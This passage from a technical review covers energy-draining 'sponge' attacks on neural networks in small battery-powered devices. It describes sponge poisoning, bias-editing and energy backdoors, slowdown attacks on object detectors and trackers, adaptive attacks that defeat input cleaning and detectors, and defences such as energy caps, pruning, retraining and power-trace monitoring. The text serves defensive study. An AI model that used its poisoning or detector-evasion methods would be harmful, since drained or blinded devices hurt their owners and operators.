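Even an accurate figure for the network overstates the effect on the device. Gu and colleagues give a formula for the delay of a system in which an attack slows one stage. The same arithmetic works for energy:

device factor = 1 + *f* × (*A* − 1)

Here *A* is the network's amplification factor and *f* is the network's share of the device's energy in ordinary use. Battery life is divided by the device factor. If *f* is 0.2 and *A* is 1.57, the highest simulated value for sponge poisoning, the device uses 1 + 0.2 × 0.57 = 1.114 times as much energy, so its battery life falls by about 10%.

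The figures in the next table are illustrative, not measured. They show the loss of battery life for other combinations if the attack changes nothing else on the device.

| Network's share of energy | *A* = 1.03 (sponge image) | *A* = 1.57 (sponge poisoning) | *A* = 10 (runaway output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 31% | 88% |

Reported attacks that increase delay show the same dilution. SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 on average but the whole camera system by a factor of 28. By the formula, tracking accounted for about 6% of the ordinary processing time. *TrackFlood* reports that the whole system on a Jetson slowed by a factor of at most 1.17, because the detector took most of the time and the attack did not slow it.

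The share *f* depends on the duty cycle as well as the hardware. In the plant-disease camera, the network accounts for 25% of all energy used, including during sleep, if the camera wakes hourly, but only 4.5% if it wakes daily. The full 1.57-fold increase would shorten battery life by about 12% in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

A camera that takes one picture a minute instead of one an hour uses about 48 times as much energy, even with a clean model. An attacker who can make the camera wake more often therefore doesn't need to tamper with the model.

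Time limits reduce the effect of a slow inference. If a device normally needs 0.1 seconds and stops after 0.5, a single attempt can take at most five times as long. The device then has no answer, and if its software tries again, the second attempt uses additional energy. A laboratory test of the model alone would not show the effect of the time limit or the retries.

### Heat

Long tests also heat up a phone's processor. The phone then slows the processor's clock to protect the hardware and keep the case comfortable to hold, which means below 42 °C according to *EnerInfer*. The task then takes longer and can use more energy in total, as Shumailov and colleagues saw when heat slowed their graphics card.

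Slowing down can also save energy, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. On Wang and colleagues' newer phone, the clean MobileNetV3 drew 9.3 watts during the first ten passes and an average of 6.3 watts during the next 90. Each later pass took about 27% longer but used about 14% less energy. Comparing a clean model on a cool phone with a poisoned one on a warm phone could therefore show a difference in either direction, even if the poisoning had no effect.

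Heat should matter much less for a sensor that wakes for a fraction of a second and then sleeps for an hour. Its battery may still deliver less energy in cold weather, so a field test has to record the temperature.

### What a sound measurement would report

A poisoned model needs to be compared with a clean model that has the same design, data and training settings, and preferably with several, because two clean training runs can produce different numbers of zeros. Comparisons of language models need particular care with prompt wording. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?*, found that the wording of an ordinary prompt changes energy use, largely by changing the number of tokens.

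An attack can look larger when idle power is subtracted from the measurements. Suppose a board draws 100 milliwatts when idle, 120 while running a clean model and 130 while running a poisoned one, and both models take the same time. The poisoned model uses 1.08 times as much energy in total, but 1.5 times as much after subtracting idle power. A study should report both ratios, because total energy determines how long the battery lasts during that work, while subtracting idle power isolates the effect on the computation.

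*SymbolicLight V2* (2026), a study of an efficient language model on an FPGA, illustrates the procedure. The researchers ran each test three times for at least a minute, subtracted idle power within each run and reported the median. They caution that subtracting idle power doesn't make two devices comparable if their sensors cover different components or their power supplies waste different amounts of power.

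The number of readings needed depends on the size of the increase. If readings have a standard deviation of 15%, reliably detecting a 3% increase takes roughly 400 readings of each kind, while a few would be enough to show a 57% increase.

Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers also state what the attacker knows and can change, whether the baseline is an average or an unusually demanding clean input, and whether any time limit or work cap was active. For a battery-powered device, the most useful additions are:

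- joules per inference as well as the ratio, since doubling a tiny amount may not matter
- the network's share of the device's total energy, including sleep and radio
- an operation count, which shows whether the model did more work or the hardware merely ran differently
- the power, running time and temperature of each run

With these figures, an engineer could apply the formula to a different battery or duty cycle.

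### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the measurements above on their own equipment. The closest they came to a field test was Shumailov and colleagues' attack on Azure's live translation service. Shumailov's team later worked with Microsoft to add sponge examples to a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which is maintained by MITRE, an American research organisation. The entry records that the technique worked in a test and isn't evidence that criminals use it.

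An attack on a small device could easily go unrecorded. Its owner would see the battery run down a little early, which also happens with age or cold. Few devices record the energy each inference uses, so an investigator would have little to compare.

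## Can a poisoned model be found and repaired?

A buyer has the best chance of catching a poisoned model before installing it, while it can still run on a test bench next to other models. Accuracy tests won't reveal the tampering, so the buyer has to measure energy use, or count nonzero activations, as the model processes ordinary inputs. This is simple to measure but harder to interpret, because a high figure may be normal for that network and task.

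### Checking a model before installation

The six clean models that Cinà and colleagues trained had energy ratios between 0.627 and 0.767. Suppose a company that has no clean model of its own rejects any model with a ratio above 0.77. All six clean models would pass, but so would a poisoned VGG16 for faces that uses up to 23% more energy than the clean one. With ResNet18 for traffic signs, whose clean ratio was 0.767, an attacker could raise energy use by less than 1% before the model was rejected.

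Published figures are a poor substitute for measurements of a clean model. ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean ratio of 0.749 in this study but 0.866 in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' work on energy backdoors. The network and images were nominally the same, so the gap probably comes from differences in the details of the training, the network or the energy estimate. A company that took 0.866 as normal could accept a model that uses 16% more energy than it should.

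An attacker can stay under a known limit by lowering λ, but how much lower λ must be depends on the task. VGG16 on faces still reached a ratio of 0.965 with λ = 1, almost as high as the 0.984 with λ = 2.5. To get below 0.77, the attacker would need a much smaller λ and would lose more than half of the attack's effect.

An energy limit can therefore reduce the damage even if the attack goes undetected, especially if the company bases the limit on the battery life it needs. Suppose the plant-disease camera had a zero-skipping chip, woke once an hour, and had to last 5.5 years, compared with 5.9 years with a clean model. Its network could then use at most about 29% more energy than normal. An attacker could stay within that limit, but the cameras would still last the promised 5.5 years.

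Counting the zero activations in each layer gives some evidence of poisoning, even without a clean model for comparison. A ReLU layer normally produces many zeros, so one with almost none is suspicious. Te Lintelo and colleagues found such layers in a sponge-poisoned VGG-16 and think a buyer could easily spot them. A weaker attack would be less obvious. Their own SkipSponge attack, which edits a finished model's biases, changed the share of zeros in some layers by only a few percentage points.

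A clean copy of a model is sometimes easy to get. If an attacker edits a popular model and uploads the altered version, a buyer can compare its file with the original publisher's. The comparison would reveal even one changed bias, however little it affected the activations. Comparing files doesn't help if the publisher's own file is poisoned, or if the uploader openly retrained the model, because legitimate retraining also changes the weights.

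A test on clean inputs would also largely miss an energy backdoor, whose effect is meant to appear only with the trigger.

### Training the energy back down

If the buyer suspects a model, more training may repair it. Cinà and colleagues reversed the sign of the energy term in sponge training, so that the new training minimises

(error on all training samples) + λ × (energy term on the chosen samples)

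Each repair step now pushes activations towards zero. In the earlier example with λ = 1, an ordinary step lowered a weight by 0.03 and a sponge step lowered it by 0.01. A repair step lowers it by 0.05.

The researchers trained each of the six most strongly poisoned models for another 100 passes through the data. They applied the energy term to 5% of the samples and started with a quarter of the original learning rate. The last column of the table shows the share of the poisoning's increase in the energy ratio that the repair removed.

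| Network and data | Accuracy, poisoned → repaired | Clean ratio | Poisoned ratio | Repaired ratio | Increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 90.9% → 90.4% | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 88% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 87.9% → 85.5% | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 88% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 92.9% → 92.7% | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 55% |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 93.2% → 90.3% | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 18% |
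| ResNet18, faces | 78.1% → 78.0% | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 136% |
| VGG16, faces | 79.7% → 78.7% | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 120% |

On faces, the repaired models used 11 to 16% less energy than the clean ones and were slightly more accurate. A company might therefore want to train with this energy term even if it has never been attacked. The repair worked much less well on traffic signs, where VGG16 kept most of its extra energy use and lost almost three points of accuracy.

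The result depends on λ and on σ, which controls how closely the smooth count follows the true count of nonzero activations. A larger σ also pulls down activations that are well above zero. For an activation of 0.1, the slope of the smooth count is about 1.7 with σ = 0.001 but only 0.002 with σ = 0.000001. The larger value was best for ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and traffic signs, but the smaller one was best for both face models, so the defender has to try several. If λ is too large, the repaired model uses very little energy but gives poor answers, and some of its neurons may stop responding.

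### Is repair too expensive for a small model?

Cinà and colleagues doubt that most victims could carry out the repair. After only a few passes, the models still used more energy than clean ones or were less accurate. A hundred passes take as much computation as training a new model, and the company in their scenario hired a training service because it lacked the computers to train one itself. The 2025 version of their paper calls the cost "prohibitive" for most users.

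That objection is reasonable for the large networks they tested, but much weaker for a network that fits on a microcontroller. Suppose a motion sensor's network needs a million multiplications per inference, and its maker has 10,000 training samples. Training on one sample takes roughly three times as much work as an inference, so 100 passes through the samples take about 3 trillion multiplications. A laptop that performs 10 billion a second would finish in five minutes. Even if it took 100 times as long, it would finish in less than a day.

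For small models, a lack of data may be the bigger obstacle. The repair needs labelled training samples, which the maker of the bird-feeder camera has because it supplied them to the training service. Someone who downloaded a trained model, or bought a device with one installed, may have none.

A company that has the data and the computing power can train a new model with code it trusts. Cinà and colleagues also conclude that throwing the poisoned model away is more cost-effective than repairing it. Repair makes more sense if the original training took far longer than 100 passes, or if the company can't reproduce it.

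### Pruning a wearable's network

Pruning is a less demanding defence, and many engineers already use it to shrink models for small devices. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues tested it in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, the wearable-sensor study mentioned in the previous section. They used two public datasets of readings from phones' motion sensors, UCI HAR and MotionSense. The network's task is to classify what the wearer is doing from these readings.

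The attack was sponge poisoning with λ = 1. The researchers trained models with sponge steps on none, 10% or all of the training samples, for 100 passes each. They then pruned every model by 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50%, in two ways. Weight pruning sets the weights of individual connections to zero, usually starting with the smallest. Neuron pruning removes whole neurons and their connections.

The four-activation example from the first section shows why pruning could help. The attacker raised the work from 6 multiplications to 12 by changing two activations from zero to 0.01. Removing the two neurons that output 0.01 brings the work back to 6, and the answer hardly changes because they contributed so little. Choosing which neurons to remove is harder in a real network, since a neuron that outputs almost nothing for one input may matter for another.

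Neuron pruning makes the network smaller, so it can reduce computation on any hardware. Weight pruning sets some weights to zero but leaves the network the same size, so it reduces computation only if the chip or its software skips the zeros.

Hasan and colleagues report that energy use and running time rose with the share of sponge samples. Removing 10% of the neurons lowered both significantly while keeping accuracy comparable. Heavier pruning lowered them further but made the models less accurate, especially when it removed neurons. Pruning weights worked better overall than pruning neurons for reducing running time and preserving accuracy.

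The experiment's most serious weakness is its hardware. The models ran on a Windows desktop with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti SUPER graphics card. Standard software for such cards doesn't skip scattered zeros, so neither sponge poisoning nor ordinary weight pruning should much change the number of multiplications. The study reports effects from both but doesn't explain how the card could have produced them.

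The energy readings are also unreliable. They came from CodeCarbon, the software estimator from the previous section, which returned zero for runs that used too little energy to register. The researchers call the energy differences "marginal" and note that even the unpoisoned model's starting value varied from run to run. Repeating each inference many thousands of times would have produced totals large enough to compare.

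Accuracy fell significantly when 10% of the samples were sponge samples, then rose again as the share increased. An operator might notice the drop at 10%, but an attacker who runs the whole training could avoid it by using sponge steps on every sample. A share close to 10% hardly lowered accuracy in Cinà and colleagues' image tests, however.

Pruning also lowered energy use in clean models. If it cuts energy use by a tenth in both a clean model and a poisoned one, the ratio between them stays the same. The useful comparison is between a pruned poisoned model and a pruned clean one, since many owners would have pruned the model anyway. The study measured both but didn't report how much pruning narrowed the gap between them.

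Gu and colleagues say the study cut the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times. Neither number appears in the study's text, and a factor of 4 would be surprising because, on a zero-skipping chip, removing every zero could quadruple energy use only if the clean energy ratio were 0.25 or less. Every clean ratio that Cinà and colleagues measured was far higher. Readings close to zero can also produce large ratios by accident. The two figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting how well pruning would protect a real wearable.

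Gu and colleagues also point out that no one has tested pruning against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker could, for example, prune the model during sponge training and spread the extra activations over the remaining neurons.

### Lowering the biases again

te Lintelo and colleagues tested cheaper repairs on both SkipSponge and sponge poisoning. They tried two of them first in their usual form, on the weights of the convolutional layers:

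- Random noise. Networks usually tolerate small random changes to their weights, so noise might disrupt an attacker's careful changes more than the model's normal behaviour.
- Clipping, which sets a limit on how large or small a weight can be, in case the attack has left unusually extreme values.

In each case, they increased the strength of the defence until the model lost 5% of its accuracy.

They then adapted the defences to target the biases that feed the ReLU layers, because SkipSponge raises them. The noise could only lower biases, and clipping affected only positive ones. They also adapted fine-pruning, which removes some parameters and then briefly retrains the model. Their version set positive biases to zero and retrained for 5% of the original number of passes. It left negative biases alone, because setting them to zero would raise them and produce more nonzero activations.

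The table shows how much more energy, in percent, the attacked models used than clean ones before and after each defence. As in the earlier SkipSponge results, the figures are estimates for a simulated zero-skipping chip.

| Attack and model | No defence | Noise, weights | Noise, biases | Clipping, weights | Clipping, biases | Fine-pruning, biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipSponge, VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
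| SkipSponge, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| SkipSponge, VGG-16, digits | 11.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| SkipSponge, autoencoder, digits | 13.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Sponge poisoning, VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 32.6 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 32.3 | 31.6 |
| Sponge poisoning, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 22.6 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Sponge poisoning, VGG-16, digits | 8.9 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
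| Sponge poisoning, autoencoder, digits | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The usual forms of noise and clipping had almost no effect on either attack on the image classifiers. The adapted defences removed most of SkipSponge's effect on the two CIFAR-10 models, where it was already small. They removed much less of it on the handwritten digits, where SkipSponge had raised energy use by 12 to 13%.

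Sponge poisoning survived nearly every defense tested on CIFAR-10. te Lintelo and colleagues think this is because it changes parameters throughout the model, so lowering some of the biases isn't enough to undo it. The main exception in the table is VGG-16 on digits, where clipping the biases removed almost all of the increase in energy use.

Noise and clipping can also lower the model's accuracy by as much as 5% while saving only 3 or 4% of its energy. Fine-pruning avoids much of that accuracy loss by retraining the model. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, it cut SkipSponge's extra energy use to 0.8% and raised accuracy from 87% to 91%, one point below the original model's. But on StarGAN, which alters photographs of faces, fine-pruning made the pictures visibly worse.

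The last defence they tried was brief retraining with a penalty on large parameters. It could cancel the extra energy use completely, but every setting that lowered energy use also lowered accuracy. They suspect that the penalty changed too many parameters at once for the model to recover in so few passes.

They didn't test Cinà and colleagues' reversed training, which they considered too resource-intensive. On CIFAR10, reversed training removed most of the effect of sponge poisoning from the same two types of network that resisted the quicker repairs. It may have worked better partly because it ran for 100 passes instead of about five, but it also acted directly on the number of nonzero activations.

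### Checking updates to a fleet

In federated learning, a server could try to filter out malicious updates before averaging them. No one appears to have tested clipping or filtering updates against an energy attack, and the privacy protections in the system Meyers describes would have kept a server from inspecting individual updates.

The server could still test each new version of the shared model before sending it out. It could install the version on one device, run a fixed set of inputs, and compare the energy used with that of the previous version. The operator would not have to find a clean model for comparison, provided that the fleet started with one. The operator would also need to keep an early version to compare against, because an attacker could raise energy use by 1% with each update. After 20 such updates, the model would use 22% more energy than the original, though no comparison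 with the previous version would have shown a large change.

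## Can a device detect or cap the extra work while it runs?

Testing a model before installation doesn't protect a device from later inputs that require extra work or from later changes to the model's weights. A limit that the device enforces as it runs can contain attacks that multiply the work many times. Attacks that remove zeros are harder to contain because they add too little work to each inference to exceed most practical limits.

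### Limits on energy and time

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence in the original sponge paper. Before releasing a model, the engineer measures how much energy or time it takes on ordinary inputs and sets a cut-off. If an inference reaches the cut-off, the device stops it and returns an error. The researchers expect this to be enough in many cases where the attacker wants to drain a battery. A self-driving car needs answers on time, so they recommend designing its vision system for the worst case and giving the car a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane.

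If the device stopped processing any sentence that reached twice the energy of an ordinary one, the attack that multiplied the English–German translator's energy use by 31 could at most have doubled it. But the device would also cut off a genuine sentence that needed more than that, using the energy without returning a translation.

The same kind of cut-off would do little for an image classifier on a zero-skipping chip. Cinà and colleagues' strongest sponge poisoning raised energy use by 23 to 57%, so a cut-off at 1.6 times the ordinary figure would never take effect. A much lower cut-off would make the device reject genuine pictures that naturally use a lot of energy. A poisoned model uses more energy on every picture, so a cut-off low enough to catch it could stop the device from answering at all. If the model was already poisoned when the engineer measured its ordinary energy use, the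 cut-off will be too high.

For models that generate text, the device can limit the length of the output. The model runs once for each output token, so this limits all the work except the initial processing of the input. The limit works whatever caused the long output, but a strict one also cuts off long answers that people need. Asking the model to be brief is weaker protection. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, one such instruction shortened ordinary responses by about 48%, but a model may ignore it and a malicious user can remove it.

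A device could limit how many layers an early-exit network runs over a period, rather than for each picture, since any single picture may need all of them. The bird-feeder camera in the earlier example used 10 million operations to reach its first exit, 50 million to reach its last, and 17 million on average. Suppose it takes one picture a second and is allowed 1,500 million operations a minute. An ordinary minute takes about 1,020 million. Under attack, the camera could run all the layers on 22 pictures and would have to use the first exit's answer for the other 38. The attacker could then raise the average work to at most 1.5 times its usual level, instead of 2.9 times. The camera's answers would be less reliable during the attack, and also whenever many birds that were hard to identify arrived at once.

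A device can also have a daily energy allowance. The plant-disease camera uses about 4,490 µWh a day if it wakes hourly. With an allowance 20% above that, its battery would last at least 4.9 years instead of the usual 5.9, whatever the attacker did. The table shows what would happen under three attacks.

| Attack | Effect of the allowance |
|---|---|
| The network uses 50% more energy | None, because the whole device uses only 13% more |
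| The network uses twice as much energy | The camera misses the last 2 of its 24 daily pictures |
| The camera wakes every minute | The camera uses up its allowance in about half an hour, then takes no more pictures that day |

The allowance saves the battery, but in the last case the attacker can blind the camera for most of every day. The camera could keep taking its scheduled pictures if it reserved part of the allowance for them.

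### Limits before and after the expensive step

Object detectors need a limit on the number of boxes. Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits what enters a step, from an emission cap, which limits what leaves it. An emission cap on non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes, can't prevent most of the computation, because most of it happens before NMS has any results to limit.

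If an attack produces 24,000 candidate boxes, they form about 288 million pairs. If the detector passes only the 4,000 most confident boxes to NMS, at most 8 million pairs remain. If it instead keeps 300 boxes after NMS finishes, NMS may still have to process all 288 million pairs. A program could stop as soon as it had 300 boxes, which would take at most about 7 million comparisons, but the common software that the survey examined finds all the surviving boxes before discarding the excess.

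Monteuuis and colleagues tested a limit of the second kind in EVADE, their evaluation of attacks on NMS. The popular Ultralytics software keeps at most 300 boxes per picture by default. With that setting, four attacks left 152 to 300 boxes in the output, compared with 6 for ordinary pictures. Lowering the limit to 10 reduced the attacks' output to 6 to 8 boxes. The lower limit protects whatever program uses the boxes next, but the test doesn't show that NMS itself ran faster. The researchers chose 10 to match the largest number of objects in any of their test pictures, and a camera on a busy street would miss real objects with a limit that low.

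A limit on candidates before NMS can be higher, since about 4,000 candidates hardly slowed the detector in Chen and colleagues' tests. They warn that a strict limit may make the detector ignore real objects. An attack that gives false boxes high confidence increases this risk, because those boxes can push real ones out of the top 4,000. According to the survey, no one has yet measured how such a limit affects NMS time under attack.

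The detector's limit on the number of boxes also limits the damage. EVADE found that on an ordinary processor, NMS could take up to 2 seconds with the most boxes YOLOv5 allows, but stayed under half a second with the most YOLOv8 allows. The difference matters for small devices without a graphics processor.

### Limiting what a tracker remembers

Some programs carry extra work over from one frame to the next. A tracker keeps a pool of the objects it is following, including some that were recently detected but no longer are. In every frame, it compares this pool with the detector's new boxes. The SlowTrack attack fills the pool with objects that don't exist.

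Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, give an example that shows why a limit on boxes isn't enough. If the detector passes on at most 5 boxes per frame and the tracker remembers a lost object for 4 frames, the pool can grow to 20 objects. Each frame then takes 20 × 5 = 100 comparisons, whereas a scene with two pedestrians takes 4. Their defence works inside the tracker:

- It always limits how many tracked objects and boxes enter each of the tracker's three matching stages. It sets the limits from ordinary video, slightly above the level that 99% of frames stay under.
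- When the number of objects or matches looks unusual, it also limits how many new objects the tracker may add per frame.
- If at least three of the last five frames look unusual, it deletes objects that are new, rarely matched or low in confidence. An object needs two of these three marks against it.

The researchers tested this on a Jetson AGX Orin board.

| Condition | Average objects in the pool | Tracking time per frame | Frames over 50 ms |
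|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, matching limits only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, limits on new objects and deletion only | 365 | 44.2 ms | 100% |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

The matching limits alone remove most of the delay, which is good evidence that a well-placed limit works. But the full defence leaves fewer than two objects in the pool, compared with about 20 in an ordinary scene. Once it starts deleting, it removes every new object, including real ones. The tracker keeps up with the video but loses most of the objects it should follow. The researchers say they aimed to keep it responsive rather than restore its accuracy.

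On ordinary video, the defence lowered a standard tracking score from 57.6 to 56.5. It added about 1 millisecond per frame, which made the system about 2% slower. If the board's power stayed the same, energy use would also rise by about 2%.

The limits on matching may not reduce work done before they apply. In a test with a tracker that also compares the objects' appearance, that comparison took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking, and the limits came too late to reduce it. The researchers also reused attacks made for the undefended system, so they didn't show how the defence would cope with an attacker who had prepared for it.

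Newer detectors that work without NMS need a limit on the boxes that enter the tracker instead. *TrackFlood* describes one that applies to both the whole picture and each region. It reduced the attack's slowdown of the whole system from 8–17% to 1–3%, but kept only 42–67% of the boxes in ordinary pictures. Few owners would give up a third or more of the real detections to avoid a 17% delay.

### Watching for missing zeros

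A device can limit its work without recognising an attack, but a detector has to recognise one, and an attacker can try to fool it. The survey describes an attack on reasoning models, ReasoningBomb, that evaded three kinds of detector in more than 98% of attempts.

An unusually high share of nonzero activations is the obvious warning sign of an attack that removes zeros. Müller and Quiring, who studied plain images, suggest monitoring this share, and Gu and colleagues describe it as a lightweight signal that works on many kinds of network. A chip that skips zeros has to identify them anyway, so counting them should take little extra energy. Counting them would take extra work on hardware that doesn't skip zeros, but the attack would do little harm there.

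False alarms are the main difficulty, because a camera facing a clear sky produces the same kind of plain image that an attacker might use. A brief attack barely affects the battery, so the device could raise an alarm only when the average work per image stays high for hours.

The monitor can detect a poisoned model only if its baseline comes from a clean one. Even then, it could easily miss the small changes that SkipSponge makes.

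### Reading a small chip's power trace

The owner of a device may have no access to the activations inside its model, but can still measure the chip's power. The detector in *AdvScan* (2026) does this on two STM32 microcontrollers, using a shunt resistor to measure the power while the network runs its last layer. The method works as follows:

1. Record the power during about 100 ordinary inputs for each label, and filter out most of the noise.
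2. Pick one recording per label as a template, and calculate how closely the others match it.
3. When a new input arrives, compare its recording with the template for the label that the network has just chosen.
4. Raise an alarm if a match that poor would be extremely unlikely for an ordinary input.

Across 318,400 inputs, the detector missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. But all the attacks were designed to cause wrong answers, not to raise energy use. The detector relies on a mismatch between the input and the label. If an attacker alters a picture of a robin so that the network labels it a crow, the power trace doesn't look like that of a normal crow. A sponge example can keep the right label, so there may be no mismatch to detect. It also mainly affects the first few layers of an image network, while the detector monitors the last one.

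The developers also tested the alarm against an attacker who knew its threshold and weakened each alteration until the alarm stopped. In 500 runs of each attack, the network was again giving the right answer by then. They didn't test an attacker who shapes the input to produce a normal power trace.

The check could use more energy than the attack adds. An inference took 0.96 milliseconds, and checking it on the same chip took another 1.64 milliseconds. If the chip draws similar power throughout, checking every input would multiply the energy per inference by about 2.7, while sponge poisoning multiplied it by at most 1.57 in simulation. Sending the recording to a second chip would take between 13 and 871 milliseconds in total, depending on the connection, and the second chip would also use power.

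*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses the same kind of measurement to detect changes to the model. While the model is known to be clean, the device records its power use during 500 runs of one fixed input. Later, it runs that input a few more times and tests whether the new recordings match the old ones. With five runs, the method caught all 1,200 altered models, some with only four weights changed, and wrongly flagged none of the 400 recordings from unaltered models. With three runs, it often flagged clean models.

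Paul and Zuzak tested their method on backdoors, retraining on wrong labels, and flipped bits, all intended to damage the model's answers, but not on energy attacks. It is more likely than the input detector to catch an energy attack, because SkipSponge and bit-flip attacks also change the model's numbers after delivery. It can't detect poisoning that happened before the owner made the first recordings, and the owner has to make new recordings after every legitimate update.

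Checking a model occasionally also uses much less energy than checking every input. For the plant-disease camera, five extra runs of the network would take about 236 µWh. That is roughly 5% of the camera's energy if it checks daily and less than 1% if it checks weekly, not counting the energy for recording and comparing the traces.

### Cleaning the input

Another approach is to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the network. DefQ, which the survey describes as the first defence designed for attacks on early-exit networks, does this during JPEG compression. JPEG represents each small block of a picture as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to fine detail, and rounds the strength of each one. DefQ chooses the rounding so that it erases the patterns that the DeepSloth attack adds. On three networks under attack, it brought the share of pictures that exit early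 back above 85%. Many cameras already compress their pictures this way, so DefQ should need little extra energy on them.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that DefQ would survive an attacker who knows about it. DefQ's designers expected it to, because rounding leaves no gradient to follow. But the attacker can treat the rounding as a smooth step when calculating the gradient, much as the attack on event-camera data did. If the cleaning is random, the attacker can average over many random versions. *GateDrain* tested an attack adapted in these ways against twelve methods of cleaning pictures, including JPEG compression, blurring, added noise and random resizing, on a system that sends uncertain pictures to a server. The attack got past all twelve and made the device send at least 99.8% of its pictures.

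Schoof and colleagues defended against attacks on NMS by randomly changing the picture's height, which they report cut NMS time by up to 90% on one YOLOv5 model. EVADE also tested a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise in repeated steps, and it brought the number of output boxes back to normal for all four attacks. But neither the diffusion model nor the JPEG compression in the same tests was tested against an attacker who had adapted to it. Diffusion models are also large, so running one on every picture would probably drain a small battery faster than the attack would.

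### Training the network to resist

Adversarial training exposes the network to attacked inputs while it learns. It adds work for the developer but not for the finished device, which makes it attractive for battery-powered products. *Can't Slow me Down* applies it to object detectors, teaching them not to find objects in the background. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. The training can also account for how many boxes the target hardware can process in time.

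Adversarial training is less successful for early-exit networks. Hong and colleagues found that it did not work against DeepSloth. However, a version of it almost completely undid the slowdown from one attack on a language model with early exits. This version trained the model on sentences with about 20% of the words swapped or replaced with synonyms. The attack had made the model run 11.5 layers on average before stopping, and the training brought this back to between 6.1 and 6.4. But the model's accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, which would be a large loss for a device that may never face an attack.

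### Limits on what the device sends to a server

A device that asks a server for help with difficult pictures can limit how often it does so. In the system that *GateDrain* describes, the attack raised the share of pictures sent from 46.3% to 99.9%. The defence gives each device a token bucket, a store of permits that refills at a fixed rate. A device that starts with *B* permits and gains *R* per second can send at most *B* + *R* × *W* pictures in *W* seconds. When the permits run out, the device uses its own network's answer.

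An attacker can get around this by registering many false devices, each with its own permits. The researchers therefore added a shared bucket for all devices that haven't proved their identity. In a simulated flood from many false devices, 99% of genuine requests then had delays under 85 milliseconds, down from about 1.7 seconds. But the server refused 52.1% of genuine requests from unverified devices, up from 2.8%, and overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. Owners can avoid most of these refusals by registering their genuine devices.

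These limits protect the server, but if it refuses a picture only after receiving it, the device's radio has already used the energy. To protect the battery, the device has to apply the limit before it transmits. The earlier estimate was for a camera that normally sends 5% of its photographs over a cellular network, and an attack multiplied its energy per cycle by 5.7. If the camera never sent more than 10%, the factor would be about 1.3.

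### Accepting requests according to the energy left

Some sensors collect energy from their surroundings and answer requests from many users. Alao (2025), in *User-Centric Secure Service Provisioning with Sustainability in Resource Constrained Platforms*, simulated a system that estimates the cost of each request before passing it to a sensor. It accepts the request only if

energy now − estimated cost ≥ reserve

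It also limits how many requests each user can make, and treats a user as suspicious when their requests exceed 1.5 times their recent average. A central server runs these checks, so the sensors don't use energy on them.

With 1,000 requests, the system fulfilled 87.7% of the legitimate ones, compared with 80.2% for a simpler version in which each sensor checked only whether it had enough energy. The sensors used about 20% of the energy they had collected, compared with about 31% in the simpler version. The filters still missed 28 malicious requests.

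The attacks were floods of requests, false identities, radio jamming, and ordinary-looking requests that covertly used a little extra energy. The last type most resembles a sponge example, but the simulation included no neural network. A real sponge example would be a problem for this rule because the system estimates energy use from the type of request, such as its data rate and level of encryption, and the work an input will cause can't be determined until the network runs it. The system could assume the worst case for every request, but the bird-feeder camera would then have to reserve energy for 50 million operations per picture when the average is 17 million. It would accept only about a third as many pictures when energy was short.

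### The tested defences compared

Of the defences in the table, only Alao's was evaluated by energy use, and that was in a simulation.

| Defence | Attack tested | What the test measured | Could the attacker adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 boxes after NMS | Four attacks on NMS | Boxes in the output | No |
| Limits inside the tracker (*TrackShield*) | SlowTrack | Tracking time, late frames and accuracy | No |
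| Limits before the tracker (*TrackFlood*) | One fixed change added to every picture | Total time and boxes kept | No |
| Sparsity monitoring | Sponge images | Share of nonzero activations | No |
| Power check on each input (*AdvScan*) | Wrong answers only | Attacks caught, false alarms and delay | Partly, by weakening the attack |
| Power check on the model (*Michscan*) | Tampering aimed at the answers | Altered models caught and false alarms | No |
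| DefQ | DeepSloth | Share of early exits | No |
| Twelve ways of cleaning pictures | Sending more pictures to a server | Share of pictures sent | Yes, and all twelve failed |
| Adversarial training of detectors | Attacks on NMS | Frames per second | No, according to the survey |
| Limits on requests to a server (*GateDrain*) | Floods of unnecessary requests | Delay, refusals and accuracy | Partly, by using many identities |
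| Energy-aware admission (Alao) | Floods, false identities, jamming and costlier requests | Requests fulfilled and energy used | No |
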